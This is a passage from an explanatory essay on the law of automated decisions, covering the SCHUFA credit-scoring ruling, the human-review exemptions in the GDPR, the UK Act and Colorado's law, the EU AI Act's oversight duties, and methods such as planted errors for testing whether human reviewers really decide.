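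OQ complained to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse, then sued the authority when it declined to act. The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness, which SCHUFA did automatically. The effect on the person was serious enough because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a loan in almost every case in which the score was too low.

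The Court of Justice was also concerned that OQ might get no explanation from either firm. If only the bank made a decision, a bank employee's involvement might take that decision outside Article 22. OQ would have no right to an explanation of SCHUFA's scoring as an automated decision, because SCHUFA would only have prepared the bank's decision. The bank couldn't explain the scoring either, since it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Treating the score as a decision gave SCHUFA the duty to explain it.

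This is close to a test of real authority. A low score could in effect veto a loan even if a high score didn't guarantee one, much as hiring software can exclude applicants without choosing who gets the job. Low scores nearly always led to refusals. That pattern alone shows only that banks' decisions matched the scores, but banks are unlikely to have reached most of those refusals independently, since they buy scores because they lack the information behind them.

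The ruling didn't ban credit scoring, but left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's practice, about which the Court of Justice expressed serious doubts. In February 2025 the Court of Justice clarified what explanation people are owed, in the case of an Austrian who had been refused a phone contract costing about €10 a month. It held that the person was entitled to learn how the firm had actually used their data to reach the result, in terms they could understand, and that a complicated formula wasn't enough.

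British courts don't have to follow either ruling, because both came after the UK left the EU's legal system. The UK Act also focuses on human involvement in taking "the decision", which makes it easier for a British credit agency to argue that only the lender decides.

### What each threshold rewards

Under the GDPR, the UK Act and California's rules, adding a human reviewer can exempt a decision from the duties that apply to automated decisions. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications, pays managers $30 an hour, and would spend $10,000 to automate the decisions and comply with those duties. Having managers read each application carefully for three minutes would cost $15,000. Having them spend five seconds on each, clicking "reject" or "accept", would cost about $420.

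An honest employer would choose between careful review and automation with safeguards, but a dishonest one would have a person approve each decision with a five-second click and call the software decision support. If the authorities have a 5% chance of catching this, the penalty must exceed about $190,000 to make it unprofitable on average.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers the regulator examined thought their recruitment software only supported decisions, but the evidence suggested they were using it to make them. In one case study, software marked candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a manager clicked on each one. A single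 hiring round can therefore include both human and automated decisions.

This makes official figures on automation hard to interpret. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the rules' effects, reports that only 1% of British businesses said they used automated decision-making in 2024. It notes that many businesses call their systems decision support instead, and infers that these systems keep some human involvement. The recruitment findings suggest that some of those labels are wrong.

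The three laws also have a less obvious effect on the people being judged. A British employer whose reviewer counts as meaningful no longer has to offer the safeguards for automated decisions, including the right to contest the result. If the reviewer is just good enough to satisfy the regulator but still misses most errors, a rejected applicant could be worse off than under full automation with a proper appeal. (Other rights, such as correcting inaccurate personal data, remain.)

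Colorado's law avoids this problem because adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt a firm from its duties. Before using covered software, a firm must tell people about it. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must explain the software's role, and the person can then correct factual errors in their data and ask for human review. But the firm must provide that review only as far as is "commercially reasonable". The law could also require the same paperwork whether the reviewer is careful or careless.

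Colorado's threshold also gives firms a reason to remove scores. The law exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a person, unless they produce an inference that materially influences the decision. A firm could replace a score of "72 out of 100" with three paragraphs about the applicant written by a language model. A summary that left out the applicant's best work could influence the decision just as much as the score, but that influence would be much harder to prove.

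### Oversight that a firm can't avoid by adding a reviewer

Under the EU's AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends first on its purpose. The list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit assessment, whether the software decides or advises. The Act exempts systems that don't materially influence decisions, such as those that only do narrow preparatory work, unless they profile people. Because scoring job applicants involves profiling them, a hiring score remains high-risk even if managers check it.

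Under Article 14, the maker must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The design must let them understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't generally require someone to review every case. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

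These duties haven't started. They were due to apply to the listed high-risk uses on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. The postponement took effect on July 27, 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

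In health insurance, California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to make any decision that care isn't medically necessary. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, but insurers can still use it to approve claims, which is a form of selective automation. Texas and Arizona passed similar restrictions in 2025.

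Requiring a doctor to review denials makes denying a claim more expensive than approving it. If a doctor costs $150 an hour and needs ten minutes to review a claim, each review costs $25. For a $100 claim, the insurer saves money by seeking a review only if there is more than a 25% chance that the doctor will deny it. The requirement can therefore help patients even if the doctor never disagrees with the software, because it discourages marginal denials.

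That benefit disappears if reviews take only a second or so, because almost any denial is then worth attempting. Plaintiffs allege that Cigna's reviews were this short, which Cigna disputes. Insurers also have a reason to describe a refusal as based on what the policy covers, since the clinician requirement applies only to refusals based on what the patient needs. A regulator enforcing such a law has to look at how insurers classify their refusals as well as who signs them.

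### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks such requirements can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight required, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Green also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms.

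The second objection is that an oversight rule can make software more acceptable without making it better. Suppose critics show that a benefits agency's fraud software makes many mistakes. The agency can answer that a caseworker always makes the final decision. The discussion then moves from whether the software is fit for use to whether caseworkers are careful enough, and the agency can blame the caseworker for the next mistake.

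The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted a similar argument in 2016, when it allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, although the defendant, Eric Loomis, couldn't examine how the company calculated it. The court allowed this partly because the score would be only one factor and judges could disagree with it. Utah's officials gave much the same answer to the doctors who wanted Doctronic's prescription pilot suspended.

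Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. The agency would bear the burden of proof, rather than the person harmed by the software.

Green's first objection is too strong as a general claim. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied made predictions worse by overruling the algorithm, but the child-protection teams in Colorado made better choices when they could see a risk score. Nobody could have told from a policy's wording which group would do well, so these results support Green's proposal more than a general distrust of reviewers. A drawback of the proposal is that agencies may keep a human process that makes more mistakes if they have to test software before using it but never have to test unaided caseworkers.

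Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, reach a similar conclusion about AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps by themselves. They argue from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about the system, can see what it is doing, have real control over it and have time to act. Passi and Singh would keep human oversight but make the companies that build and deploy agents share responsibility for it.

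The main reply to Green is that human reviewers serve purposes besides catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several, including giving reasons for a decision, taking responsibility for it and treating the affected person with dignity. A benefits claimant may want to know why the agency stopped their payments and to tell somebody that it confused them with another person, even if the software is right more often than caseworkers.

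This reply works much better for appeals than for routine approval. A caseworker who checks the software's result before the decision often has the same file the software used. In an appeal, the claimant can supply new evidence, such as a payslip or proof of identity. This gives the reviewer a good reason to disagree with the software, and using it takes less skill than spotting the error unprompted.

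But an appeal helps only people who make one, and the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that very few patients appealed. A right to contest decisions therefore can't replace testing the system, and Green's proposal doesn't require giving up appeals. It is sensible to require evidence before a system is adopted and to keep appeals easy afterwards, whether or not a reviewer approves each case.

### Proving that somebody really decided

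When a legal rule depends on whether a person was involved in a decision, a firm may have to prove that one was. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance that was open for consultation until May 29, says that the person should have the training to understand the system and the authority to change the result, and should consider the relevant data. This review has to happen in every case, before the decision takes effect. Designing the software doesn't count as human involvement, and neither do spot checks, because the unchecked cases still have none.

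By that standard, renewals in Doctronic's planned later stages would count as automated decisions even while doctors still read every case, because that review would come after the renewal.

Four kinds of evidence could help to show whether involvement is real.

| Evidence | What it can show | How token review could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Whether reviewers had time to read the file | They leave the file open without reading it |
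| Override rate | With a known error rate, the most errors they could have caught | They override cases at random |
| Authority | Whether they could act on a doubt | Their workload leaves no time for doubts |
| Planted errors | Whether they notice and correct mistakes | The planted errors are too obvious |

**Time per case** is better at exposing token review than at proving real review. Nobody can assess a ten-page application in three seconds, but a person can spend five minutes on one without paying attention. Averages can also hide token review. If a manager spends four minutes on each of 100 green candidates and three seconds on each of 300 red ones, the average is just over a minute. An auditor should therefore ask for separate times for accepted and rejected candidates.

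**The override rate** means little without an estimate of how often the software is wrong, and even then it only sets an upper limit on the mistakes reviewers caught. If a careful second reading suggests that 500 of the software's rejections are wrong, reviewers who overturned 500 rejections might have caught all the mistakes or none. A legal minimum for overrides would be a bad idea, since reviewers could meet it by reversing correct decisions.

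The ICO's *Human review* recommends logging each override and the reason for it. Reasons for agreeing matter too, because most token reviews end in agreement. But a language model can now write a plausible reason in seconds, so a full log is weaker proof of meaningful review than it used to be. An auditor could ask reviewers to explain a few of their recent decisions without looking at the log.

**Authority** to override is necessary, but it may exist only on paper. The auditor should check whether an override takes effect without a supervisor's approval, and whether people who override often get worse appraisals. A target for keeping stays close to the algorithm's projection, like the one STAT reported at UnitedHealth, is better evidence of employees' real authority than their job descriptions.

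**Planted errors** are the most direct test of whether a reviewer will act when the machine is wrong. An employer could add 50 invented applications from well-qualified people, give them red scores and count how many the manager puts forward. Because the applicants are invented, nobody loses a job to the test. If the manager puts forward 40, their true rate of doing so is probably between 67% and 89%, compared with between 2% and 16% if they put forward only 3. Fifty cases are enough to tell a working safeguard from a token one, but not to rank two fairly good reviewers.

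The ICO lists something similar, "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, as an option. But such a test measures how a reviewer usually behaves, and can't prove that they paid attention to a particular applicant. Someone disputing a rejection also needs a record of what the reviewer looked at, when they looked at it, and what they could have changed.

None of the four laws requires testing reviewers with planted errors. Colorado's comes closest to making such tests necessary, because it defines meaningful human review partly as review by someone who doesn't "default to the system output", and a signature or a low override rate can't establish that. The state's attorney general must adopt rules on human review by January 1, 2027, and British ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. Neither would need a new statute to ask for evidence that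 reviewers correct mistakes.
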